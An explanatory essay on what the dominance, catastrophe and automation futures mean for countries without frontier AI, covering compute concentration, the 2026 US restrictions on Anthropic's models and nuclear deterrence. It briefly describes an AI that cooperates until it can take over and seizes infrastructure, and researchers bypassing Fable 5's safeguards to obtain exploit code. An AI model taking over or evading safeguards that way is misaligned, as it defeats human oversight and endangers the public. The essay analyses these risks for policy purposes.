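# What different AI futures mean for countries without frontier AI

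## Countries without frontier AI and the three futures they face

A country without frontier AI, or non-frontier country, is one that hosts no developer of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. In practice, this means every country except the United States and China. These countries range from France, which has nuclear weapons and a company that trains its own AI models, to states with hardly any data centres. People in all these countries use AI systems or compete with them for work, while companies and officials elsewhere decide how the systems behave and who may use them. How these countries fare will depend partly on their own policies and partly on how far AI advances, which experts dispute.

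### Which countries belong to the group

Much of the writing on these countries calls them "middle powers". International relations scholars have never agreed on a definition, and writers on AI tend to reserve the term for the most advanced economies outside the United States and China. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) argues that wealth is the wrong test, because Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding obligations on AI providers in its sample, and Brazil and Chile are legislating ahead of several G7 members.

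They therefore define an "AI middle power" by its position in the AI economy. No frontier developer is currently headquartered there, so its government cannot set rules for how models are made. It still has some influence over how companies deploy models and what they must prove about them, through its market size, regional standing or regulations. It has to govern models "built elsewhere, by companies it cannot license or tax".

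Schwab and colleagues count a jurisdiction as hosting a frontier developer if any company headquartered there had, by 30 July 2026, trained a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, the threshold in California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025. France and Canada are the boundary cases. Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada both train and release general-purpose models, but third-party estimates put both below the threshold. A fixed threshold will become outdated as the frontier moves, since a company could cross 10^26 operations while remaining well behind the leaders.

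The sample includes France, Germany, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the European Union; India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan; Israel and the United Arab Emirates; Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa; Brazil, Canada, Chile and Peru; and Australia. It leaves out most of the world's countries, many of which would probably not meet the definition because their markets are small and their neighbours do not copy their laws. The older, narrower sense of "middle power" remains useful for comparing strategies. It means a non-frontier country with a large or advanced economy and a capable state, such as France, Japan, India or Canada. Kenya falls outside this sense because, although it has some regulatory weight, it cannot finance what Japan can.

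### Who holds the compute and the models

Compute is the processing power needed to train and run AI, and most of it comes from specialised chips in data centres. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which draws on customs records, estimates that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including the chips China makes itself, which leaves roughly 18% for everyone else. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts world capacity at the equivalent of 17.1 million Nvidia H100 chips, after growth of 3.3 times a year since 2022. At that rate, a country that keeps its capacity constant loses about two thirds of its share within a year.

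Those percentages describe where the chips are located. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These companies run data centres in many countries, so they own part of the 18% located in other countries.

Counts of models show a similar pattern. For 2025, Stanford HAI lists 50 notable models from the United States, 30 from China, five from South Korea and one each from Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. Epoch AI's staff compile the underlying list by hand, and it is not exhaustive. A model with authors in two countries counts for both, and models can qualify through citations or historical interest, not only through performance. South Korea's five models suggest that it has a serious AI industry, but they are weak evidence of how far it is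 from the frontier.

Concentration is even greater at the frontier itself. Since 2023, every model that has led the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, has come from the United States. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. China nevertheless counts as a leading state because its developers follow within months and its government can restrict or direct them. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* calls the AI world bipolar for much the same reason. It reports that the European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea hope to gain an advantage in some part of the supply chain, such as chips, energy or talent, and to profit from using AI widely even if others invent it.

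### The frontier premium and the possibility of a runaway lead

The frontier premium is the practical gap between the best AI systems and open or cheap alternatives. How much a country loses by not using the best system depends on this premium, and the access restrictions of 2026 have made that a practical question. The main alternatives are open-weight models, whose trained parameters are published so that anyone with enough compute can run them. According to Epoch AI, the best of these have lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, or eight points on its index, which is about the distance between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A benchmark gap is only a rough guide to the premium. The premium may be close to zero for translating official forms, but a four-month lag could do serious harm to a defender who needs to find a software flaw before an attacker does.

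Two developments could make a modest gap permanent. The first is automated AI research, in which AI does most of the work of building better AI. While people do the research, a follower can hire the leader's researchers, read their papers and copy their products. Once AI systems do it, a developer's speed of progress depends mainly on how good its existing systems are, and the leader has the best ones. A small lead would then grow. Shortages of compute or energy might slow this process, though AI could also help to design and produce better chips. Segal concludes that if AI systems improve themselves rapidly and training stays this expensive, middle powers will never catch up.

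The second is artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. It goes well beyond artificial general intelligence, which would perform most cognitive tasks about as well as the most competent people. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that ASI might be as far ahead of humans as humans are of frogs or fieldmice. A state that controlled such a system might gain a decisive strategic advantage, which means enough superiority to defeat or coerce every other actor with little harm to itself. No state has this advantage today. Even the United States, with the world's strongest armed forces, could not attack a nuclear-armed rival without risking the loss of its own cities.

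### The three futures

*The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, divides expert opinion about where AI leads into three broad groups, the dominance, extinction and replacement doctrines. The corresponding outcomes are a dominance future, a catastrophe future and an automation future.

| Future | Speed of progress | Human control | State system | Clear example of a proponent |
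|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | ASI within years, on some forecasts between 2026 and 2029 | Operators keep control of ASI | One state can subdue all the others | Leopold Aschenbrenner |
| Catastrophe | Equally fast | Humans lose control, permanently | Collapses or loses its meaning | Eliezer Yudkowsky |
| Automation | Usually slower, though some proponents expect rapid progress | AI does not escape human control on a catastrophic scale | Survives, as does a recognisable economy | Yann LeCun |

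The case for a dominance future has two steps. First, automated research puts the leader too far ahead for anyone to catch up. The leader then applies its AI to weapons: cyberattacks that disable an opponent's means of retaliation, missile defences that undo mutual deterrence, and large swarms of autonomous drones. With these it could stop every other AI programme by threat or force. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and others who make this case want a coalition of democracies around the United States to reach this position first, but they treat China as a serious contender.

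Both steps have critics. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces in ways that even ASI would struggle to overcome. They also cite analysts who expect espionage to make any lead short-lived. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who expect very fast progress, lend support to this second objection in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They think China could probably steal the recipe for training an AI that surpasses human researchers, and perhaps the model itself. That would weaken American dominance but would not help Brazil or Japan.

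People who foresee a catastrophe accept most of the same timetable but do not expect anyone to solve the alignment problem in time. This is the technical task of making an AI system act on its operators' goals. Loss of control could come suddenly, through a system that cooperates until it can take over, or gradually, as companies and armies hand over decisions because their competitors have done so. A superintelligent system with its own goals would seek energy and computing infrastructure, and would eventually take them from human use. Estimates of the probability vary widely. Amadori and colleagues list more than 95% for Yudkowsky, a pioneer of the field, 50% for the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, 10–25% for Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic (a figure that includes deliberate misuse), and zero for the Turing Award winner LeCun. Nobody has a method for checking these estimates, so they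 are better evidence of disagreement than of the size of the risk.

The automation future covers the widest range of views. Some proponents expect workers to keep their jobs and do them with AI, as happened with earlier machines, while others expect the demand for human labour to vanish. They agree that AI will not let one state seize control of the rest and that people will still take part in the economy, if only as consumers and owners of capital. Most also expect slower progress and doubt that current methods will be enough for general intelligence. Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, are exceptions. Both have written essays in which AI advances very fast and automates most jobs while states continue to exist.

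Amadori and colleagues concede that many experts hold views from more than one category. Some who mainly expect dominance also see a considerable chance of catastrophe, and some who fear catastrophe accept that states will compete for dominance and think the competition makes disaster more likely, because rivals will skimp on safety. The paper mentions Amodei in connection with all three doctrines. Amadori and colleagues also have a position of their own, since two of them work at ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence. The taxonomy is still useful for sorting outcomes, though other divisions are possible, such as the four scenarios of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The outcomes can also follow one another, and a country could spend several years in something like the automation future before entering one of the other two.

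### How fast AI is speeding up AI research

Two of the three futures depend on rapid automated research, so evidence about its progress matters even to countries that have no part in it. The most detailed evidence comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that a small team spent 11 weeks examining employee surveys and Anthropic's internal data on model performance, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, and found no obvious bottleneck that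 would prevent further acceleration in the coming year.

The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the benchmark analysis. It falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying it could help other developers accelerate, so outsiders cannot retrace the reasoning. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for automated research.

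Even the middle of that range matters for followers. If open-weight models stay four months behind while the frontier moves twice as fast, their gap in capability doubles. It is harder to tell from a study of a single company whether one leader is pulling away from its rivals.

Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calculated that AI alone now multiplies the speed of progress by 1.7, or 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale. Three months earlier, the chance of this happening by November 2026 was less than 4% under even their most aggressive model. All of them now expect that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather keep its AI researchers and dismiss the humans than employ the world's best human team without AI. They put the chance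 of AI that outdoes top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35–65%. Their simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to the middle of 2028. The METR assessment was their largest single source of evidence, so their forecast does not independently confirm it.

A 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, cited by Rendall and colleagues, produced a much later forecast, with a 50% chance that AI will outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. The survey is broad, but its respondents answered before three years of rapid progress, and Rendall and colleagues note that estimates have fallen swiftly since. Sceptics point out that even brilliant inventions have to be procured and produced before they change an economy. A government has time to train engineers and build power stations if it plans for 2047, but if it plans for 2027 it has to work with the assets and alliances it already has.

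### Governments, citizens and firms

The national interest of a country without frontier AI includes at least three different sets of interests. Companies there usually want the best model at the lowest price, wherever it comes from. A domestic developer such as Mistral or Cohere gains from rules that favour local suppliers, though its customers may end up paying more. The government may accept those higher prices for the sake of security, or simply for the prestige of having a domestic developer.

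The interests of governments and citizens can diverge more seriously. Amadori and colleagues summarise Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine's argument about an "intelligence curse", named after the resource curse of oil states. Rulers who draw their income from oil depend less on a productive, educated population, so they have less reason to provide schools or liberties. Similarly, if AI workers come to produce most wealth, the owners of capital can rent them, and ordinary people lose the leverage that came from being needed. The argument is a conjecture, and the record of oil states is mixed (Norway is the usual counterexample), but it is a reason to ask who inside a country would receive the gains from AI as well as how large they would be.

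The governments and AI companies of leading states do not always want the same things either. Segal warns that AI companies could cut weaker states off from data, compute or models in a dispute over taxes or content moderation, and Washington may not want this. He also recounts how the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the two fell out over surveillance and autonomous weapons. In China, he says, the Communist Party clearly controls the companies. A foreign government that relies on American AI must therefore satisfy both Washington and the companies. In a dominance future it might also have to satisfy someone else, since whoever controlled an ASI could seize power from the government that had made the promises.

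## How access to frontier AI is granted and withdrawn

A hospital in Madrid that wants to use the best American model depends on several parties. The developer must agree to serve it, the US government must not object, and a cloud provider often has to run the model in its data centres. If the hospital uses the model through another company's software, it may have no contract with the developer. These dependencies hardly mattered until recently, because developers sold their best models to almost anyone who could pay. In 2026 Anthropic, and then the US government, began to choose who could use them.

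### The restrictions of April to July 2026

On 7 April, Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview, which it did not plan to release to the public. The model was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and it had already found thousands of serious ones. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists the partners that would use the model to secure their own systems, among them Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. All the named partners are headquartered in the United States. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access.

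Anthropic soon wanted to add about 70 companies, and the White House objected. Officials had security concerns and believed Anthropic had less compute than its competitors, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. Anthropic expanded access on 2 June, after working with the government for several weeks. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries, including operators of power, water and healthcare systems. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* lists 14 of the countries, citing the Financial Times: Australia, Canada, India, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and eight European countries. None of the 14 is in Africa, Latin America or Southeast Asia.

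On the same day, an executive order asked developers to submit new models voluntarily for government testing 30 days before general release. A classified threshold determines which models the order covers.

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 went on general sale with safeguards that block most cybersecurity requests, while Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a small number of Glasswing partners. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter barred all foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone but kept its older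 models available.

The two sides disagree about the cause. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code to exploit the flaw. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said this amounted to a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the flaws minor and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same ones.

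On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to an approved set of American organisations. OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models the same day but gave them only to a small group of partners, about 20 according to The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026). OpenAI writes in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it did this at the government's request, and that such a process should not become the long-term default. Winter-Levy writes in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026) that the government "barred" a public release, but OpenAI's account mentions no order.

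The Commerce Department lifted its controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had added a filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, and had promised the US government expanded early access to future models. The government later dropped the limits on GPT-5.6 as well.

Foreign partners waited longer for Mythos 5. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, received it only in September, after Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1. According to a Financial Times report cited in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, Britain's AI Security Institute did not get to test the newer model before its release, the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute. Comparable American bodies did get access.

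### Who can cut access, and by what power

A developer needs no special legal power to turn a customer away, because it writes the terms of service, sets the price and decides who qualifies. In October Anthropic reorganised its programme for security professionals into three tiers, each with its own level of access. Foreign governments have little control over such decisions. The EU's AI Act comes closest to providing it. As RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* points out, the Act lets the EU's AI Office demand information and evaluate general-purpose models. These powers do not oblige a company to serve Europeans.

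The US government's main tool is export control. The Commerce Department can require a company to get a licence for a particular export by sending it an "is informed" letter, which takes effect at once, without public consultation. Commerce had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but never before to control access to an AI model. A related rule on "deemed exports" treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country.

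Lawyers doubt that these rules fit, mainly because it is unclear whether someone who sends a prompt to a model and reads the reply has received an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that calling this an export is a considerable stretch. The user never sees the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, and Commerce stated in 2016 that merely potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it. The letter also cited a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, yet the letter applied to Canadians and Danes.

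The Commerce Department could answer that a user who asks enough questions can copy much of what the model does, or that some answers are themselves controlled information, such as instructions for a cyberattack. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considers the legal basis plausible on its face. But he notes that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to bring remote access under export control, which would hardly have been necessary if the law already covered it.

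These doubts offer foreign buyers little reassurance. Anthropic obeyed within hours, and the government lifted the order a week after a user of the models sued. In July, the head of the export control bureau told a congressional committee that no other agency had reviewed the decision and that none was required to, as S&P Global (2026) reports. Developers also did what the government wanted in April and in the case of GPT-5.6, without any known legal order. A developer that depends on the government for contracts and goodwill has good reason to comply with a request.

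Cloud providers also control access. Customers could use Mythos Preview directly or through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, though Google offered it only to a select group of its customers. When the June order ended, users of these clouds had to wait until each service was reconnected. US export rules have traditionally treated cloud computing as a service they don't cover, but US sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. Microsoft has promised its European customers that it would go to court against an order to suspend service. Amazon invests in Anthropic, rents it compute and resells its models, and Amazon researchers also wrote the report that led to the shutdown.

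Buyers may also have to cut off some of their own workers. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, published after the June order, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to find every internal tool, automated agent and sales platform that might call the banned models, and to check which foreign employees or contractors could reach them. A multinational based in Chicago might therefore have to block its engineers in Bangalore from using the models. Customers who buy software built on a frontier model may not know which model it uses until it stops working.

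### How allied governments reacted

Allies objected more to being excluded than to the idea of control. A European Commission spokesman agreed that the new models raised serious cybersecurity concerns, but said emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). Anthropic had offered the EU access to Mythos only days before the order. Brussels then took the matter up with the White House, because the decision was no longer Anthropic's. Britain asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to an anonymous source cited in The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026).

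Bloomberg Government's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026) quotes Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, as saying that nobody had done anything wrong, but that Canada and others would be at fault if they failed to "build out and diversify". In France, politicians called for faster support for Mistral, and the government's advisory council on AI described the order as a further step towards making such cut-offs normal.

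At the G7 summit in mid-June, leaders discussed a scheme that would give "trusted partners" access to the most advanced systems. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) warns that such a scheme will make countries outside it more afraid of falling behind. Japan or Germany could reasonably expect to be included, but Peru or Kenya would have less reason to. If the scheme secured access for the richer allies, they would also lose their main motive for helping other countries get it.

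### Why restrictions may return

The June order grew partly out of a quarrel between one company and one administration, but Leicht's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* argues that developers and the US government have lasting reasons to restrict access: distillation, misuse and scarce compute.

Distillation means training a weaker model on a stronger one's outputs. The copier sends the stronger model a huge number of questions and trains its own model to reproduce the answers. This costs far less than discovering the same abilities from scratch, and it doesn't require stealing the weights. Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories, including China's DeepSeek, of doing this to its models. A developer can make distillation harder by selling only to customers it trusts, but that would hurt companies outside China too. In a separate essay on importing AI, Leicht describes "shameless distillation"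 as part of how developers such as Mistral and Cohere keep up, so a crackdown could weaken the domestic alternatives that middle powers hope to fall back on.

Misuse was the official reason for the June order. Safeguards can reduce it, but Anthropic doubts that any developer can currently make a model that nobody can trick. If Anthropic is right, each more capable model gives the government a new reason to limit who may use it. Fable 5's safeguards are also cautious enough to block many harmless requests and pass them to an older model, so a foreign programmer with full legal access may still not get Fable 5's full ability.

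Compute is scarce because every answer an AI gives uses some. An AI company that takes on a new customer may have to divert chips from existing customers or from its own research, whereas a software company can sell another million licences at almost no cost. Countries also cannot stockpile AI as they can oil. In a shortage, American customers would probably come first, and foreigners might face higher prices or rationing long before anyone cut them off. Some governments try to reduce this risk by hosting data centres in return for access.

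These pressures may not all last. More data centres would ease the shortage of compute, and American companies lose sales whenever Washington shuts out their customers. Rozenshtein thought the government itself wanted a quick settlement in June, because a long ban could shake confidence in the American AI industry. Chinese developers would also gain from a long ban, and RUSI reports that Singapore's national programme already builds on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models.

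### How far behind the alternatives are

The value of access depends on the frontier premium. RUSI is cautious about figures such as Epoch AI's four-month lag for open-weight models. It finds that some open-weight models have come close to the frontier on cybersecurity benchmarks, but closed models are still better at the hardest exploitation tasks. Anthropic's test of the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 is consistent with this finding. Kimi matched Fable 5 on the flaws in the Amazon report, but those flaws were simple, so the test provides little evidence about difficult ones.

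A single company's lead can disappear quickly. In early June, Anthropic expected many competitors to have models like Mythos Preview within six to 12 months. By 26 June, less than three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI had reported that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with it on one test of exploiting software flaws. Competition between two American companies protects foreign buyers against high prices and against a refusal by one of them, but the US government can restrict both companies.

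Older capabilities also become cheaper. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Terra, the middle model of its new family, performs about as well as the earlier GPT-5.5 at half the price. The newest capabilities remain expensive. Mythos Preview was to cost $25 per million input tokens (the word fragments that models process) and $125 per million output tokens after its free credits ran out. GPT-5.6 Sol costs $5 for input and $30 for output, and the smallest model in its family costs $1 and $6.

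The lag could also grow. Leicht points out that companies following the frontier need more and more compute to keep up, while most of the revenue goes to the leaders. He also thinks Chinese companies are moving away from open release. If they stopped publishing their weights, countries could keep running the models they had already downloaded, but these would become outdated within months.

These measurements all use models that outsiders can test, and developers sometimes have stronger ones. According to Anthropic, many of its partners had used Mythos Preview for several weeks before it was announced in April. If developers kept their best models entirely to themselves, the published lag could shrink to zero while the real gap widened. Most American companies would then lack access to the best models, as foreign companies would, though the US government might still have it.

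### What a delay costs

Much useful work only has to meet a fixed standard. A tax office that sorts letters needs a system accurate enough for the job, even if a bank in New York has a better one. If a new model would save the office €1 million a month more than its current one, a four-month delay would cost it €4 million. After that, it would save as much each month as it would have without the delay. Falling prices make the delay less costly. For work of this kind, an open-weight model on a local server, which nobody abroad can switch off, may be the sensible choice.

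In a contest, a model's usefulness depends on how it compares with the opponent's. Leicht gives cyber defence, financial trading and services sold at scale as examples. A consultancy in Warsaw may use AI far better than anything available a year earlier and still lose clients to a competitor with a better model. He calculates that a few American firms had a two-month head start with Mythos Preview by late May, and argues that similar delays could compound as models take on more valuable work. This is plausible where an early lead brings in customers or data that the follower cannot win back. Where customers can switch easily, a company that gets the same model two months later should recover most of what it lost.

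Cyber defence is the clearest case of a contest, but even there the harm from delayed access depends on the software a country uses. By June the Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. When Microsoft or the Linux developers repair one, users everywhere benefit if they install the update. But nobody in the programme would have checked software that a Peruvian ministry wrote for itself. A country with many such systems therefore loses more from a delay than one that runs mostly standard products. It also needs people to check and repair the flaws a model finds, which Anthropic says is now the bottleneck.

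A country's security also depends on whether attackers have access. While a model is limited to a few vetted defenders, most criminals cannot use it either, so a country outside the programme may be no less safe from them than before. The danger comes when a comparable model leaks or goes on sale without safeguards before the country has had time to prepare. Some intelligence agencies, however, may already have access. Chatham House notes reports that Anthropic engineers help the US National Security Agency (NSA) use Mythos in operations against adversaries, so a government that is not a US ally has to consider that it might be a target.

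The June shutdown probably did little harm to most users. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few businesses could have depended on it, and Anthropic's previous models still worked. A similar order against a model that hospitals and banks had used for a year would be far more disruptive.

### Who hears first about newly found weaknesses

Other governments may come to depend on Washington for information as well as access. When the June order ended, Anthropic promised to tell the US government quickly about serious ways around its safeguards and to share its threat reports with the government before publishing them. It also agreed to join a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the executive order of 2 June had set up among US agencies. Anthropic's announcement included no similar promise to allied governments.

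If an American developer's unreleased model found a mathematical weakness in widely used cryptography, US agencies would probably hear about it first, and allies would depend on those agencies or the developer for the details.

It makes sense to tell few people about such a weakness before anyone can repair it, because each recipient could leak or exploit it. But knowing the details would help a government decide which systems to replace first. If it had read only a public warning, it would know to hurry but not whether its banks, identity cards or diplomatic messages were most at risk. Buying access to the best public model might not help, since the model that found the weakness would not be for sale.

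## What a country loses if one state gains lasting dominance

A government that loses access to the best AI for a few months can wait, buy a weaker model or complain to Washington. These remedies work because no state is strong enough to ignore all the others. If one state gained and kept a decisive strategic advantage, other countries would have only what that state let them keep.

Critics doubt every step from automated AI research to such an advantage, but their objections offer more comfort to some countries than to others.

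### From a research lead to new weapons

Amadori and colleagues summarise an argument that once AI does the research, any gap between the leader and the rest "could only grow over time". This is right about the gap in capability, but the leader's head start in time may not grow. Suppose two developers have the same chips and methods, and one starts six months after the other. If each developer's speed depends only on how good its AI is, the follower reaches every stage six months after the leader. But as research speeds up, those six months contain more progress. The leader's AI is about 1.4 times as capable as the follower's if capability doubles every year, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month. For the delay to lengthen, the leader needs some other advantage, such as more chips (which American developers have), better secrecy or a way to sabotage its rivals.

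The leader would therefore have perhaps only a few months to do something decisive. Aschenbrenner thinks this could be enough, because a few months' lead might be the difference between AI at roughly human level and AI far above it.

So far, followers have kept fairly close. The best open-weight models trail the frontier by four months, only slightly more than the three months that Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives for October 2025, though the gap in cyber capabilities is six to seven months. Even a lagging model can do damage. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. But people still did much of the research in this period, so the record is weak evidence of how followers would fare once AI did nearly all of it.

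Even if the leader pulls far ahead, it still has to turn ideas into weapons, and slow diffusion matters at this stage. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Fearon gives the example of an AI with a brilliant design for drone swarms. The state still has to build factories, organise production and train units to use the drones. This takes thousands of small decisions by people who want different things and do not tell each other everything they know, and a more intelligent AI does not remove those conflicts.

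Leicht makes a similar point about industry in an interview with Reed (2026). If a new material takes 24 months to become a product, it hardly matters that one country discovered it a few months before another. But he expects this delay to protect other countries less as companies automate manufacturing. Each round of building, testing and redesigning would then take less time, and the leader would start every round first.

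Delays also hurt defenders. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that the United States began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031, and that even modest changes to warheads typically take a decade. A leader with automated factories might field a new weapon in two or three years, long before a country building at today's pace could respond. The slow-diffusion objection is therefore strongest if production stays slow for everyone.

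### Whether nuclear retaliation survives

A nuclear-armed country can deter an invader that is much stronger in every other way. Fearon's example is North Korea, which has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but which the United States cannot safely invade. He compares conflicts between conventional armies to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually wins, and conflicts between nuclear powers to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker state can win if it cares more about the outcome, as it usually does when its own survival is at stake.

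To overcome nuclear deterrence, a leading state would have to destroy all of its opponent's nuclear weapons at once, cut the communications needed to launch them, or stop nearly every missile in flight. Fearon doubts that AI could make any of these methods reliable. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right the first time, with no realistic test beforehand. The opponent could also add decoys, disconnect its systems from outside networks, or deliver weapons without missiles.

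Submarines are especially hard to find. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani explain that seawater blocks radar and that modern submarines are so quiet they occasionally collide with one another. A single submarine that survived an attack might carry as many as 200 warheads. They add that this protection might not hold if AI progress is very fast, because the defender could have no time to adapt.

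Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that disarming strikes have been too expensive rather than impossible. AI could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s, he says, because so much of that cost is paying engineers and administrators. The leading state could then afford dense networks of radar and laser satellites to look for submarines, underwater drones to follow them, and tens of thousands of interceptors in space. The lagging state would still have to pay the old prices for its countermeasures.

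A tenfold saving looks optimistic on Pimpale's own figures. At the two rocket companies he examines, research and administration make up roughly half to two thirds of spending. If AI made both free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. For a tenfold fall, production and material costs would also have to drop by two thirds or more. Pimpale expects some of this, since component prices also include a lot of engineering work. But his example is a hundredfold fall, in which an interceptor used against a $1 million missile goes from $10 million to $100,000. A tenfold fall would only make the interceptor cost as much as the missile.

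Nuclear deterrence between the largest powers seems likely to outlast the first years of very advanced AI, unless automated industry arrives almost as quickly as the AI. Smaller arsenals are less safe from attack. Britain, for example, relies entirely on submarines and normally has one of its four on patrol, so an attacker might need to find only that one and destroy the rest in port.

Most countries have no nuclear weapons. Fearon accepts that AI could make armies better at taking territory from them, much as drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. He guesses that military AI would favour defenders if both sides had it, because attackers have to cross open ground, but a country without frontier AI might not have it. Japan and Germany rely on an American promise of nuclear protection, which would not protect them from the United States itself. One state could therefore come to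 dominate most of the world even if Russia or China could still deter it.

### The separate costs of being dominated

The most basic loss is the ability to resist. The United States could already defeat the armed forces of most countries, but casualties, the expense of occupation and the reaction of other states make it hesitate. Cheap autonomous weapons would reduce the first two deterrents, and a decisive strategic advantage would largely remove the third. Many countries would also depend on foreign technology to fight. Tech Policy Press describes middle powers that are quickly bringing AI into their armed forces while relying on foreign chips, models and infrastructure, often with little protection if the supplier withdraws them.

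A defenceless country may have to give up whatever the dominant power demands. Reed suggests this could be land, a military base or a resource. President Trump has repeatedly said that he wants the United States to own Greenland, which belongs to the Kingdom of Denmark. Denmark can refuse partly because seizing the island could break up NATO, which still benefits the United States. A state that no longer needed allies would have less reason to accept the refusal.

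Most governments would probably lose some freedom to set policy before they lost any territory. *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (Leicht, AI Frontiers, 2025) describes a strategy in which great powers make exclusive deals that trade access to AI for a country's resources or manufacturing capacity, and attach conditions to each export approval. The conditions might cover taxes on technology companies, data protection or trade with the other great power. The country would still hold elections, but voters would have fewer policies to choose from.

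A country without frontier AI would also have a smaller share of world income. Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, imagines the United States producing 99% of world output. It now produces roughly a quarter. If output in every other country tripled, the US economy would have to grow about 900-fold to reach 99%. A country that now produces 4% of world output would then be three times as rich but produce about 0.05% of the total.

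A country's share of world output matters when it competes with others for something scarce, such as chips, energy or military strength, even if most of its people would be glad of the extra income. If the United States had 99% of world output, it could match the combined income of all other countries by spending about 1% of its own, and it could spend that 1% on weapons.

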